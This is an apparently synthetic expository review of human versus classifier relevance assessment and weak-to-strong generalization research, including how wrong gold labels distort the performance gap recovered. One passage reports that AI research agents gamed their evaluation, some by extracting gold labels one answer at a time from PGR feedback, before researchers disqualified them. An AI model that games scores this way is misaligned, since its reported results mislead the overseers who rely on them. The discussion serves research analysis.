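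The second row contains the best evidence that training averaged out the user's mistakes. A person who would have recognized 57% of the relevant documents trained a system that presented 4% of the collection, including 94% of the relevant documents. But only about one in 17 of the documents it presented was relevant, so the system had narrowed the search without identifying which of those documents were relevant.

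With a single assessor, the system greatly reduced the reading and raised precision, but F1 stayed about the same. Recall rose only when a second assessor joined. The full manual review in the first row had no second assessor, so some of the gain comes from having two people. The system contributed by identifying what the second assessor should review. Having a second assessor read everything and a third settle the disagreements would have required more than 567,528 further judgments per topic, while this method needed about 750.

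On one topic, the two alternate assessors had recalls of 0.34 and 0.59, but the systems they trained found relevant documents at nearly the same rate. Cormack and Grossman take such results as evidence against "garbage in, garbage out". These results don't contradict the 25% penalty that Webber and Pickens found, since neither trainer was the official assessor, and both systems may have done worse than one trained on the official judgments.

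The human scores are partly hypothetical. The alternates had judged about 300 documents per topic, but the system presented almost 23,000, so the simulation must have used some rule to make most of the user's decisions. The precision of a full manual review is especially uncertain, because it depends on how many irrelevant documents the alternates would have marked relevant among the hundreds of thousands they never saw.

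### Roger Christman's three reviews

The second experiment started from a complete manual review. Roger Christman, senior state records archivist at the Library of Virginia, had gone through 401,960 emails from the administration of Governor Tim Kaine to decide which ones the public could see. For each email, he first decided whether it fell under a legal hold concerning the Virginia Tech shooting. If it didn't, he decided whether it was an archival record and, if so, whether to restrict access to it.

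Christman's original decisions trained the system. At least two years later, he judged a sample of 2,798 emails again without seeing his earlier decisions, and these new judgments took the place of the second assessor's. His first two judgments differed on 901 emails. About two months later, after reading more than 10,000 emails from another department, he judged those 901 a third time, again blind, and this third judgment counted as the truth.

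| Decision | Recall, manual | Recall, with system | Precision, manual | Precision, with system | Emails read, manual | Emails read, with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 401,960 | 40,522 |
| Archival record | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 381,819 | 332,410 |
| Restricted | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 146,594 | 38,048 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 310,196 | 136,993 |

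Average precision rose by 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.07, and recall did not change significantly. The system saved much less reading on the decision about archival records, which made up a large part of the collection, than on the other two decisions.

Cormack and Grossman understate this result when they write that no difference exceeds 0.5% and that the methods are about equally accurate. Their table shows a gain of 5 percentage points in precision and 2 in F1, so the 0.5% is probably a mistake for 5%. The gain is still modest, and the average rests on only three decisions by one person.

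The separation between training and scoring was also weaker than in the TREC 4 simulation. When Christman's first two judgments agreed, that answer was treated as correct, so any mistake he made both times went undetected, which raises the scores of both methods. After the third round he said it had been "a challenging review", and Cormack and Grossman infer that many of the disputed emails were hard to classify, which makes his disagreements with himself less likely to have been random slips. In the third round he also tended to agree with whichever earlier judgment had rejected the email. He may have been more careful by then, or his standard may have become stricter.

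### Which criticisms the 2017 design answers

Critics had raised five main objections to the comparison based on the 2009 Legal Track. The two 2017 experiments address them in different ways.

| Objection | TREC 4 simulation | Kaine emails |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers lacked skill, training or supervision | Experienced NIST assessors, mostly former National Security Agency analysts | A senior archivist doing his official job |
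| They had a different idea of relevance from the final judge | Still applies | One person throughout, though his standard may have moved |
| The teams had exceptional skill or resources | An automatic system with no settings to adjust | The same system |
| The appeals favored the teams | No appeals; the key was two decades old | No appeals, but the key includes decisions that trained the system |
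| The final judge was biased and not blind | The alternates didn't know the official judgments | Both later reviews were blind |

The hardest objection to remove is that assessors may have different ideas of relevance. In the TREC 4 simulation, the alternate assessors may have lost points because they understood a topic differently from its official assessor, without misreading anything. Combining them with the system still improved results by the official assessor's standard, but we can't tell from that improvement how many careless mistakes the system caught.

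Both experiments still have a weakness, because they reused decisions people had made under other conditions. In a real review, this system shows the most promising documents first, and that order can influence a person's judgments. Cormack and Grossman say that nobody had yet studied this effect for a ranking that changes as the user works. The barristers in Ireland worked with such rankings, and some developed their own ideas of relevance. Harbison and colleagues don't establish that the ranking caused this, and they saw the same behavior with more than one review tool.

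### The dispute over final review by attorneys

*Humans Against the Machines* (2020), by the litigator Robert Keeling and others, argued that lawyers had read too much into the earlier studies. It said research had not shown that predictive coding, a common name for classifiers in legal review, was simply better than people, or that anyone should use it without human training and final review. The article also presented a new case in which attorneys read the documents that a classifier had selected. It reported that their review raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% and lowered recall by only 2.67 percentage points.

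Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* that these figures were wrong. The article that reported the figures had left out some of the counts needed to check them, so Grossman and Cormack worked backward from its other statistics. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) acknowledged the miscalculation in *Humans Against the Machines* and published the missing counts.

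| | Original article | Estimate by Grossman and Cormack | Correction by Keeling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, classifier alone | 80.69% | 80.69% | 77.84% |
| Precision after attorneys' review | 96.4% | 89.31% | 85.98% |
| Recall, classifier alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Recall after attorneys' review | 72.33% | 71.69% | 71.57% |

The corrected precision was even lower than the critics' estimate, and the gain was about half what the article had reported. In the sample of 1,602 documents, the attorneys removed 161 of the 355 that subject experts considered non-responsive, but also 57 of the 1,247 responsive ones.

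Grossman and Cormack called it unremarkable that final review trades recall for precision. They added that both methods were forms of technology-assisted review, and that a single case without confidence intervals can't establish that either is superior. Keeling and colleagues answered that the attorneys had kept hundreds of thousands of non-responsive and possibly confidential documents from going to the opposing party, and that F1 had risen from 0.764 to 0.782. Although both of their titles include the phrase "reaffirming the superiority" of human attorneys, they denied claiming that human review was superior in absolute terms.

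Keeling and colleagues also estimated a recall of 92.7% for everything the client finally handed over, including attachments to selected emails. This estimate combines a sample taken before the review with another taken from the documents left out. Harbison and colleagues later criticized such estimates, partly because the people checking the documents left out have a reason to find as few relevant ones as possible. Both sides also had interests in the argument. Grossman and Cormack invented a widely used method of technology-assisted review, and Keeling and his coauthors worked in or advised on legal review.

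The evidence from the two sides conflicts less than their titles suggest. The corrected case supports adding people to a classifier when precision matters, and the 2017 study supports giving human reviewers a classifier, but neither shows that classifiers can replace people or that people can replace classifiers.

### What the systems did alone

In most of these comparisons, people and a system working together achieved the higher accuracy. A person had checked everything Waterloo submitted in 2009, and the best results of 2017 depended on two rounds of human judgment. The systems in the Verizon study classified documents alone, but their lead over the re-reviewers depends on the original attorneys' judgments being a fair answer key.

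The Kaine emails allow one more test of a system on its own, because Cormack and Grossman also report the system's overlap with each of Christman's first two reviews.

| Overlap between | Legal hold | Archival record | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christman's first and second reviews | 80.6% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
| System and first review | 79.1% | 70.2% | 67.9% |
| System and second review | 79.9% | 62.1% | 55.8% |

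The system's high overlap with the first review is expected, because it learned from those judgments. The second review is the better test because the system had not seen it. On the legal hold and archival records, the system predicted Christman's second judgments about as well as his own first judgments did. On restricted records, it did 8 points worse than his first judgments.

Cormack and Grossman conclude that the system's judgments were about as good as Christman's. That seems right for two of the three decisions, but it does not show that the system outperformed him. Some of the overlap between their judgments may also come from mistakes that Christman made in both reviews and that the system learned from the first.

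## How strong students depart from weak supervisors

On the Kaine emails, a classifier nearly matched the archivist who had trained it but did not clearly beat him. But in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, large language models outperformed the small models that had labeled their training data in nearly every setting. The size of their gains depended on the task, the training method and the kind of mistakes in the labels.

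### Results on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. In the first round of experiments, the students simply trained on their supervisors' labels.

| Task | What the model decides | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | A yes-or-no question, for example about ethics, science or sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
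| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student are close in size |
| Reward modeling | Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

In the paper's summary of its results on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when its supervisor is at the level of the much older GPT-2. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was only about 25%.

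On chess, larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller ones with the same supervisor. Some students of very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without puzzle training. PGR doesn't reveal this harm, because it compares the student with its supervisor and not with its own performance before training.

Reward modeling is the task most like relevance assessment, because its gold labels record people's preferences. Burns and colleagues leave open why students did so poorly on it. No remedy worked on every task. Passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped on chess, only slightly on language tasks, and not at all on reward modeling. First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised PGR on reward modeling by roughly 10 to 20 points.

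The language results might be too optimistic, because the students' earlier training had probably included similar questions and answers. Burns and colleagues ran a test with image models whose earlier training had used no classification labels. Their supervisor, an older image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7% (a PGR of 0.58), and another reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9% (a PGR of 0.42). A student can therefore surpass its supervisor without earlier exposure to labeled answers.

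### The confidence loss

Plain training rewards a student for copying its supervisor. Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which also rewards the student for sticking to its own answers.

1. The supervisor gives a probability that the answer to a question is yes, say 0.3.
2. The student gives its own probability, say 0.8.
3. The method rounds the student's probability to 1 or 0. It sets the cutoff so that exactly half of the examples in each training batch round to 1, because the datasets contain equal numbers of yes and no answers.
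4. The student then trains toward a mixture of the two:

target = (1 − *w*) × supervisor's probability + *w* × student's rounded answer

The weight *w* starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. At *w* = 0.75, the target in this example is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Plain training would have pulled the student down toward 0.3, but this target moves it slightly further toward yes.

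With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It was slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it lowered performance on some datasets.

The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so the target is still 0.825 if the right answer in the example above is no. Training then reinforces a mistake that the supervisor had avoided. The method corrects more mistakes than it reinforces only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. This was true of large students on most of these benchmarks. On the dysarthria query, a student that had assumed the wrong reader would become more confident in that interpretation.

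The cutoff creates a further problem for search, where relevant documents are rare. If 10% of a batch is relevant, rounding half the batch to "relevant" mislabels at least 40% of it. Burns and colleagues report poor results with confidence losses on highly unbalanced data. For unbalanced tasks, they suggest using the supervisor's predictions to set the share rounded to "relevant", but a student would then accept documents at the same rate as an over-generous assessor.

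### Students learn the task first and the mistakes later

After plain training, students often agreed with their supervisors on more items than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied some mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, both give the same wrong answer on at least 10%.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss further reduced students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly on items the supervisor had labeled incorrectly. In a few settings, the student matched the gold labels more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

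Students tended to start copying their supervisors late in training. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 on reward modeling, but finding that point requires gold labels. When Burns and colleagues used agreement with the supervisor on held-out items to decide when to stop training on language tasks, PGR was 10 points below the best possible. Rising agreement with the supervisor late in training can therefore mean that a student is losing corrections it had already made.

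A student may also encode the right distinction internally even when its answers don't reflect it. Burns and colleagues used gold labels to fit a linear classifier to the students' internal activations. Its accuracy averaged 72% before the students trained on weak labels and 78% afterward, which was noticeably better than the students' own answers. Full training on gold labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had made the correct distinction easier to extract, but extracting it still required gold labels.

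### Equal error rates, different kinds of error

Burns and colleagues suspected that students gain more when their supervisors' mistakes are hard to copy. To test this, they built artificial supervisors for SciQ, a set of science questions. Each student was a linear classifier that used a language model's internal features.

One kind of supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could in principle reproduce all of its mistakes. Students of these supervisors improved very little on them. For comparison, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped gold labels until they were only as accurate as those supervisors. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. In a third test, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with copyable mistakes. The student reached about the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips, so it had filtered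 out the noise but kept the systematic errors. We would expect the same from a classifier trained by a reviewer who is both tired and mistaken about a guideline.

They then altered the gold labels of several language datasets. In each case they flipped as many labels as a real small supervisor had got wrong, but they chose the items in different ways:

- at random;
- the longest questions, or the shortest;
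- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least sure of its answer;
- the questions that the strong ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence.

The error rate was the same for every type of error, but PGR varied greatly between types. Students quickly learned to copy errors that depended on length. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training. With a real supervisor's errors, they often improved at first and then began to copy the errors.

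In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to the text of every question, so a student could easily copy it. PGR fell to 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with around 0.2 and 0.8 on the original questions. Future models may have the same problem, because they will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their students were fairly bad at imitating small models, which may make the main results look too good.

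An assessor's error rate therefore isn't enough to predict how well a student will do. The barristers who came to associate certain words with relevance were making mistakes that a student could easily copy.

### When misfit equals improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. They call the disagreement misfit:

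student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

All three quantities are average squared differences. Error measures the difference from the truth, and misfit measures the difference between student and supervisor after training.

Suppose relevance runs from 0 to 10 and two documents look identical to the student, so it has to give both the same score. Both are truly a 5, but the supervisor gives them 4 and 8. The student fits these labels best by giving both documents a 6. The supervisor's mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the misfit between the student's scores and the supervisor's labels, measured the same way, is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The student's error is 1, which is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit.

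Now suppose the supervisor was right and the documents really are a 4 and an 8. Training goes as before, so the student still gives both a 6 and the misfit is still 4. But the supervisor's error is now 0 and the student's is 4, so the misfit measures how much accuracy the student has lost.

The theorem excludes the second case by assuming that the student can represent the truth. It also assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels, and that the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. The set is convex if training adjusts only a model's final linear layer. Under these assumptions, the trained student is the point in the set closest to the supervisor. The truth lies in the same set, so the angle at the student between supervisor and truth is at least 90 degrees, and the inequality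 follows from Pythagoras's theorem. A second version of the theorem allows for limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth, but it adds error terms.

In simulations and in predictions of molecules' properties, the gain roughly matched the misfit. The match was looser on one molecular dataset, for which Charikar and colleagues report detailed results with eight supervisors. There, the students' errors were 1.07 to 1.24, and the gain was 0.04 to 0.17 smaller than the misfit.

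Charikar and colleagues also swapped the two models, so that the better one was the supervisor. Misfit then matched the accuracy the student lost. The same thing happened without a deliberate swap when both models had too little data for their initial training, because the larger model had learned worse features than the smaller one. So we can't tell from a student's size alone whether its misfit is accuracy gained or lost.

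The 2024 theorem covers only numerical predictions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the approach to classification, using measures based on the probabilities the models assign. A guarantee about those probabilities doesn't guarantee how many yes-or-no decisions are right.

Disagreement with the supervisor also lowered students' accuracy on some real language tasks. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, trained students on weak labels for a set of ethical judgments. In all four pairs of models, plain training left the student less accurate than its supervisor. One supervisor, Llama 2 7B, had an accuracy of 79.0%, and its student, Llama 3 8B, had 60.5%. The items the student newly got wrong must have outnumbered those it corrected by 18.5% of all items. The same student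 model reached 86.5% when trained on gold labels, so it was capable of doing better on the task.

### Correction through similar examples

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a different explanation, which applies to classification. Their supervisor for film reviews was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label.

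The rule mislabels an enthusiastic review just because it calls the villain horrible, but it correctly labels some paraphrases of the same review. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the mistake without also getting those paraphrases wrong, which would raise its training loss. But a student that looks only at individual words can reproduce the rule exactly and learn nothing more.

The theorem works with each true class separately. If *e* is the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half, then

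student's error ≤ disagreement + *e*(1 − 1.5*x*) + 2*eu*/(1 − 2*e*)

The expansion, *x*, measures how well correctly labeled examples connect to mislabeled ones. With an expansion of 0.9, a group containing half of the correctly labeled examples has neighbors among at least 45% of the mislabeled ones. *u* is the share of examples with at least one neighbor that the student answers differently. The theorem also requires that disagreement and instability together stay below a limit.

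If *e* = 0.20, *x* = 0.9 and *u* = 0, the bound is the disagreement minus 0.07. A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 20% of examples has an error of at most 13%, which is a guaranteed improvement. A student that disagrees on 30% could have an error of up to 23%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Lang and colleagues measured these quantities on the film reviews. The table gives the student's worst result from five training runs, and the bound comes from a tighter version of the theorem.

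| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with supervisor | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The student disagreed with the rule far more often on positive reviews, but improved on it only on negative ones. If the worst disagreement and the worst error came from the same run, the student corrected the rule on 9.5% of negative reviews and made new mistakes on 2.5%. The corresponding figures for positive reviews were 13.5% and 15.5%.

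More disagreement lowers the bound on the student's error in Charikar and colleagues' formula but raises it in this one. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The first assumes the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can, so any remaining disagreement comes from parts of the labeling it cannot copy. The second allows the student to disagree for any reason and relies on the correctly labeled neighbors of each mislabeled example to limit its error. Using either result requires some knowledge of the correct labels that can't be obtained from the disagreement alone. The neighbors also don't help when a reviewer wrongly rejects every email about a child's football game, because the similar emails are mislabeled too.

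### What supervisor and student each know

Both theories describe disagreement after training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the difference between supervisor and student before training predicts the gain. Its similarity measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities.

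Goel and colleagues trained students in 12 pairs of models on 15 of the OpenAI study's language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed more from the supervisor's (r = −0.85 between similarity and gain). Much of this correlation reflected the initial gap between the two models' accuracies. Adjusting for that gap weakened it to −0.35, which is still statistically significant. Goel and colleagues note that a correlation doesn't show that dissimilarity causes the gain.

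The results also show that the strong ceiling isn't really a maximum. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% afterward. The supervisors averaged 79.2%, and the students trained on gold labels averaged 86.3%. PGR calculated from these averages is 3.3/7.1 = 0.46. But the supervisors were right on some items that the gold-trained students got wrong. A model that combined both groups' knowledge would have reached 89.2%, and with that figure as the ceiling, the students' PGR falls to 0.33.

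Goel and colleagues then examined items where the supervisor and the gold-trained student differed. When only the gold-trained student was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time, which suggests that it drew on what it already knew. When only the supervisor was right, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but some may be lucky guesses, since the original tasks were yes-or-no questions.

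Supervisors and students with different strengths may become harder to find. Among 130 language models available by early 2025, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, a model will gain less from being trained by another model, and both will be more likely to miss the same errors.

### Estimating when to trust the supervisor

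Another approach is to leave out labels that are probably wrong. Guo and Yang asked the supervisor each multiple-choice question several times with the options in a different order, and kept the half of the questions on which its answers varied least. On the ethical judgments, this raised the Llama 3 student from 60.5% to 80.9%, just above its supervisor. In two of the four pairs, the student still scored below its supervisor. The filter can't remove a wrong label if the supervisor gives the same wrong answer every time.

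Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead train a small neural network to recognize when the supervisor is right.

1. The supervisor answers questions from a dataset with known answers, and the researchers mark each response right or wrong.
2. The network, called a trust function, learns to predict these marks from the supervisor's internal activations.
3. The supervisor labels a new dataset without known answers. The trust function scores the labels, and the student trains only on those with the highest scores.

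In one experiment, the trust function learned from one set of multiple-choice questions and then selected labels for five other sets. The supervisor, a small model (Qwen3-0.6B), averaged 52.6% on the tests, but 98% of the labels the trust function selected were right. The largest student trained on these labels reached 87.1%, compared with 87.0% for the same model trained on an equal number of gold labels. Across eight students, training on the filtered labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on gold labels in five cases, better in one and worse in two.

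The gain over unfiltered labels was smaller than this suggests. The largest student scored 79.4% before training and 86.0% with unfiltered weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery starting from the student's score before training, so unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement and filtered labels 101%. PGR starts from the supervisor's score instead, so the student would have had a PGR of 0.78 without any training. A high PGR can therefore reflect mainly what the student could already do.

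The supervisor was much weaker on competition mathematics. It solved only about 4% of the test problems, and 69% of the labels the filter kept were right. The larger of its two students still rose from 18.9% to 26.6% with these labels, compared with 27.4% with gold labels. Unfiltered labels gave 26.0%, so the filter again added little.

Trust functions transferred well between datasets with the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A change in the relevance standard would also be a problem, even if the format stayed the same. A trust function trained on labels from assessors who accepted any useful document would still rate generous labels as trustworthy after the searcher asked for exact answers only.

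Such filters also tend to select easy examples, which may not teach a student to handle hard ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy, correctly labeled chess puzzles, the models improved on average but did no better on hard puzzles than before training, and sometimes did slightly worse. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' results in mathematics are more encouraging, since they trained their trust function on easier problems than those in the final test.

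### AI agents searching for better methods

AI agents that design training methods themselves have achieved much higher PGRs. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran their own experiments and shared their findings. They could submit predictions for a test set as often as they liked and get back a PGR. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, much like the one on which Burns and colleagues had the least success.

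Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used the supervisor's labels sparingly. It first searched the student's activations, without labels, for a direction that separated better replies from worse ones. This search couldn't determine which end of the direction meant "better", so the method chose the end that agreed with most of the supervisor's labels. It then gave much less weight to training examples where the supervisor and this direction disagreed. Finally, it adjusted the student to give confident answers that didn't change when the two replies switched places.

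Like the confidence loss, that last step rewards a property that wrong answers can also have. A student that always preferred the longer reply would be just as confident and consistent. The PGR scores helped the agents discard methods that had gone wrong this way, but those scores came from gold labels, which a real supervisor of a stronger model wouldn't have.

The 0.97 is also somewhat inflated, because the agents used the test scores to guide their search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others worked out the gold labels of individual items by changing one answer at a time and watching how the PGR changed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task.

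On new datasets, which are a fairer test, the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking computer code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgments, which were much weaker on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Performance rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that the model's initial preferences between replies, as measured, were too weak to show which of the supervisor's labels needed correcting.

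## How wrong gold labels distort the performance gap recovered

A weak-to-strong experiment deliberately includes wrong labels, because the student has to overcome its supervisor's mistakes. The gold labels can also be wrong, but researchers usually treat them as correct.

In these experiments, the researchers train the supervisor and the strong ceiling on some gold labels and score all three models on others. Mistakes in the training labels can make the models worse, while mistakes in the test labels change only the models' scores. Those mistakes still affect PGR because it is calculated entirely from the scores.

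### Random errors cancel out

By the earlier formula, a model with true accuracy *a* scores *a* − *g* + 2*gr*, where *g* is the share of wrong labels in the key and *r* is the model's error rate on those items. If the key's errors are random and unrelated to the model's, this becomes *g* + *a*(1 − 2*g*), so the difference between two models' scores is 1 − 2*g* times the true difference. PGR divides one such difference by another, so the factor cancels. With *w*, *s* and *c* for the true accuracies of supervisor, student and ceiling,

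measured PGR = (1 − 2*g*)(*s* − *w*) / [(1 − 2*g*)(*c* − *w*)] = (*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*)

Suppose the true accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling are 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, so the true PGR is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. If 10% of the gold labels are wrong at random, the models score 0.66, 0.78 and 0.82, and PGR is 0.12/0.16, which is still 0.75. The estimate is only less precise, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 16 and chance fluctuations in the scores have a larger effect on the ratio.

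### Errors that some models share

The cancellation fails if the models repeat the key's errors at rates that don't follow from their accuracy. With r_w, r_s and r_c for the error rates of supervisor, student and ceiling on the items that the key has wrong,

measured PGR = [(*s* − *w*) + 2*g*(r_s − r_w)] / [(*c* − *w*) + 2*g*(r_c − r_w)]

The table keeps the same three models and the same 10% of wrong labels, and changes only which models share the errors.

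| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Score if errors are independent | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Score if r_w = 0.5, r_s = 0.2, r_c = 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Score if r_w = 0.5, r_s = 0.8, r_c = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

If a student model avoids most of the errors in the gold labels but the ceiling model repeats them, the student appears to have recovered about a third of the performance gap, although it actually recovered three quarters. A student that repeats most of the errors appears to outperform a ceiling model that is actually 5 points more accurate.

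The measured PGR is correct only if (r_s − r_w)/(r_c − r_w) equals the true PGR, (*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*). If r_w = 0.5, r_c = 0.8 and the true PGR is 0.75, the student would have to repeat 72.5% of the key's errors. The measured PGR is too low if the student repeats fewer and too high if it repeats more.

### Why models share the key's errors unequally

Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor and the ceiling on gold labels from the same datasets as the test items, but trained the student only on the supervisor's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that later studies adopted the same procedure. If the gold labelers had a consistent habit, the ceiling could learn it directly, while the student could learn it only from the supervisor's labels. This would raise r_c above r_s and make PGR too low.

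*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses a variant in which the weak score comes from a small chat model and the ceiling is a strong model trained on gold labels. That training gives the ceiling model a chance to learn the habits behind the labels. The weak model may never have had that chance, so r_c and r_w could differ even more.

Models do learn such habits. ImageNet is a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, with one label per photo. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the same procedure produced its training and validation sets, so a systematic fault in one is likely to occur in the other. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) examined photos labeled "desktop computer". Most of them also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are ImageNet categories too. A model that picked one of the correct labels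 at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time because they had learned which correct answer the official label was likely to be.

Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, found an extreme case among classifiers that assign subjects to scientific records. On fine-grained subjects, F1 was about 0.54 when the test labels came from the same routine indexing as the training labels, but about 0.03 on independently verified labels. The models ranked subjects better than their yes-or-no decisions suggest, so badly placed cutoffs may explain part of the drop.

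Another reason is that people tend to mislabel hard items, and a small model will often get the same items wrong. The supervisor in the example errs on 30% of all items but on half of those the key mislabels, as we would expect if the key's errors are concentrated in hard items. A stronger student may get many of these items right and lose credit for it.

The student can also share more of the key's errors than the ceiling does. When test scores guide the search for a method, as they did for the AI agents in the study by Wen and colleagues, the search favors any method that happens to reproduce the key's mistakes, while the ceiling's score stays fixed. Nobody has shown that this contributed to the agents' high PGR, but we can't rule it out from the scores alone.

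### What relabeling ImageNet changed

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates how many labels are wrong in ten common test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged items whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions, and five online workers then judged each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. The estimate for ImageNet was about 6%, but it rose to nearly 20% when experts also reviewed images that the algorithm had not flagged, mainly because many photos fit several labels or none.

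Correcting the labels hardly affected the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the 1,428 images with a clear corrected label, NASNet-large fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. NASNet-large gave the incorrect official label on 19.6% of these images and the correct one on 66.3%. For ResNet-18, the figures were 6.5% and 82.4%.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at reproducing systematic labeling errors, which would make r_c larger than r_w in a weak-to-strong experiment. The evidence for this is mixed. The algorithm took its suggested corrections from ResNet-50's predictions, so the corrected labels may favor similar models such as ResNet-18. Some of the simplest models in the study, including AlexNet, also did worst on the corrected labels.

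The effect on overall accuracy was also small. On the mislabeled images, NASNet-large scored 47 points lower with the official labels than with the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 scored 76 points lower. These images made up only 2.9% of the test set, so the official labels added about 0.8 points to NASNet-large's lead. An error of that size hardly matters if the supervisor and ceiling are 20 points apart, but it does if they are 5 points apart.

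Beyer and colleagues relabeled the ImageNet validation set more thoroughly. They collected candidate labels from several models, asked five people whether each candidate was present in the photo, and accepted any label that passed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. Several recent models matched the new labels better than the old labels did.

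A change like this would alter PGR even if every model kept its rank. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling score 65%, 75% and 85% on the old labels, for a PGR of 0.50. If the student's lead over the supervisor shrinks at the first rate, from 10 points to 8.6, and the ceiling's lead over the student shrinks at the second, from 10 points to 5.1, PGR on the new labels is 8.6/(8.6 + 5.1) = 0.63. The rates come from models with ordinary training, so they might not apply to a student trained by a weak supervisor.

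Wrong labels matter more on difficult images. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the best of 103 models scored 62.5% on a sample of hard ImageNet photos, and 70.5% once the corrected classes also counted as right. About half of its original errors were on photos where none of the originally accepted labels was correct. The ranking changed less, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 between the old and new orders.

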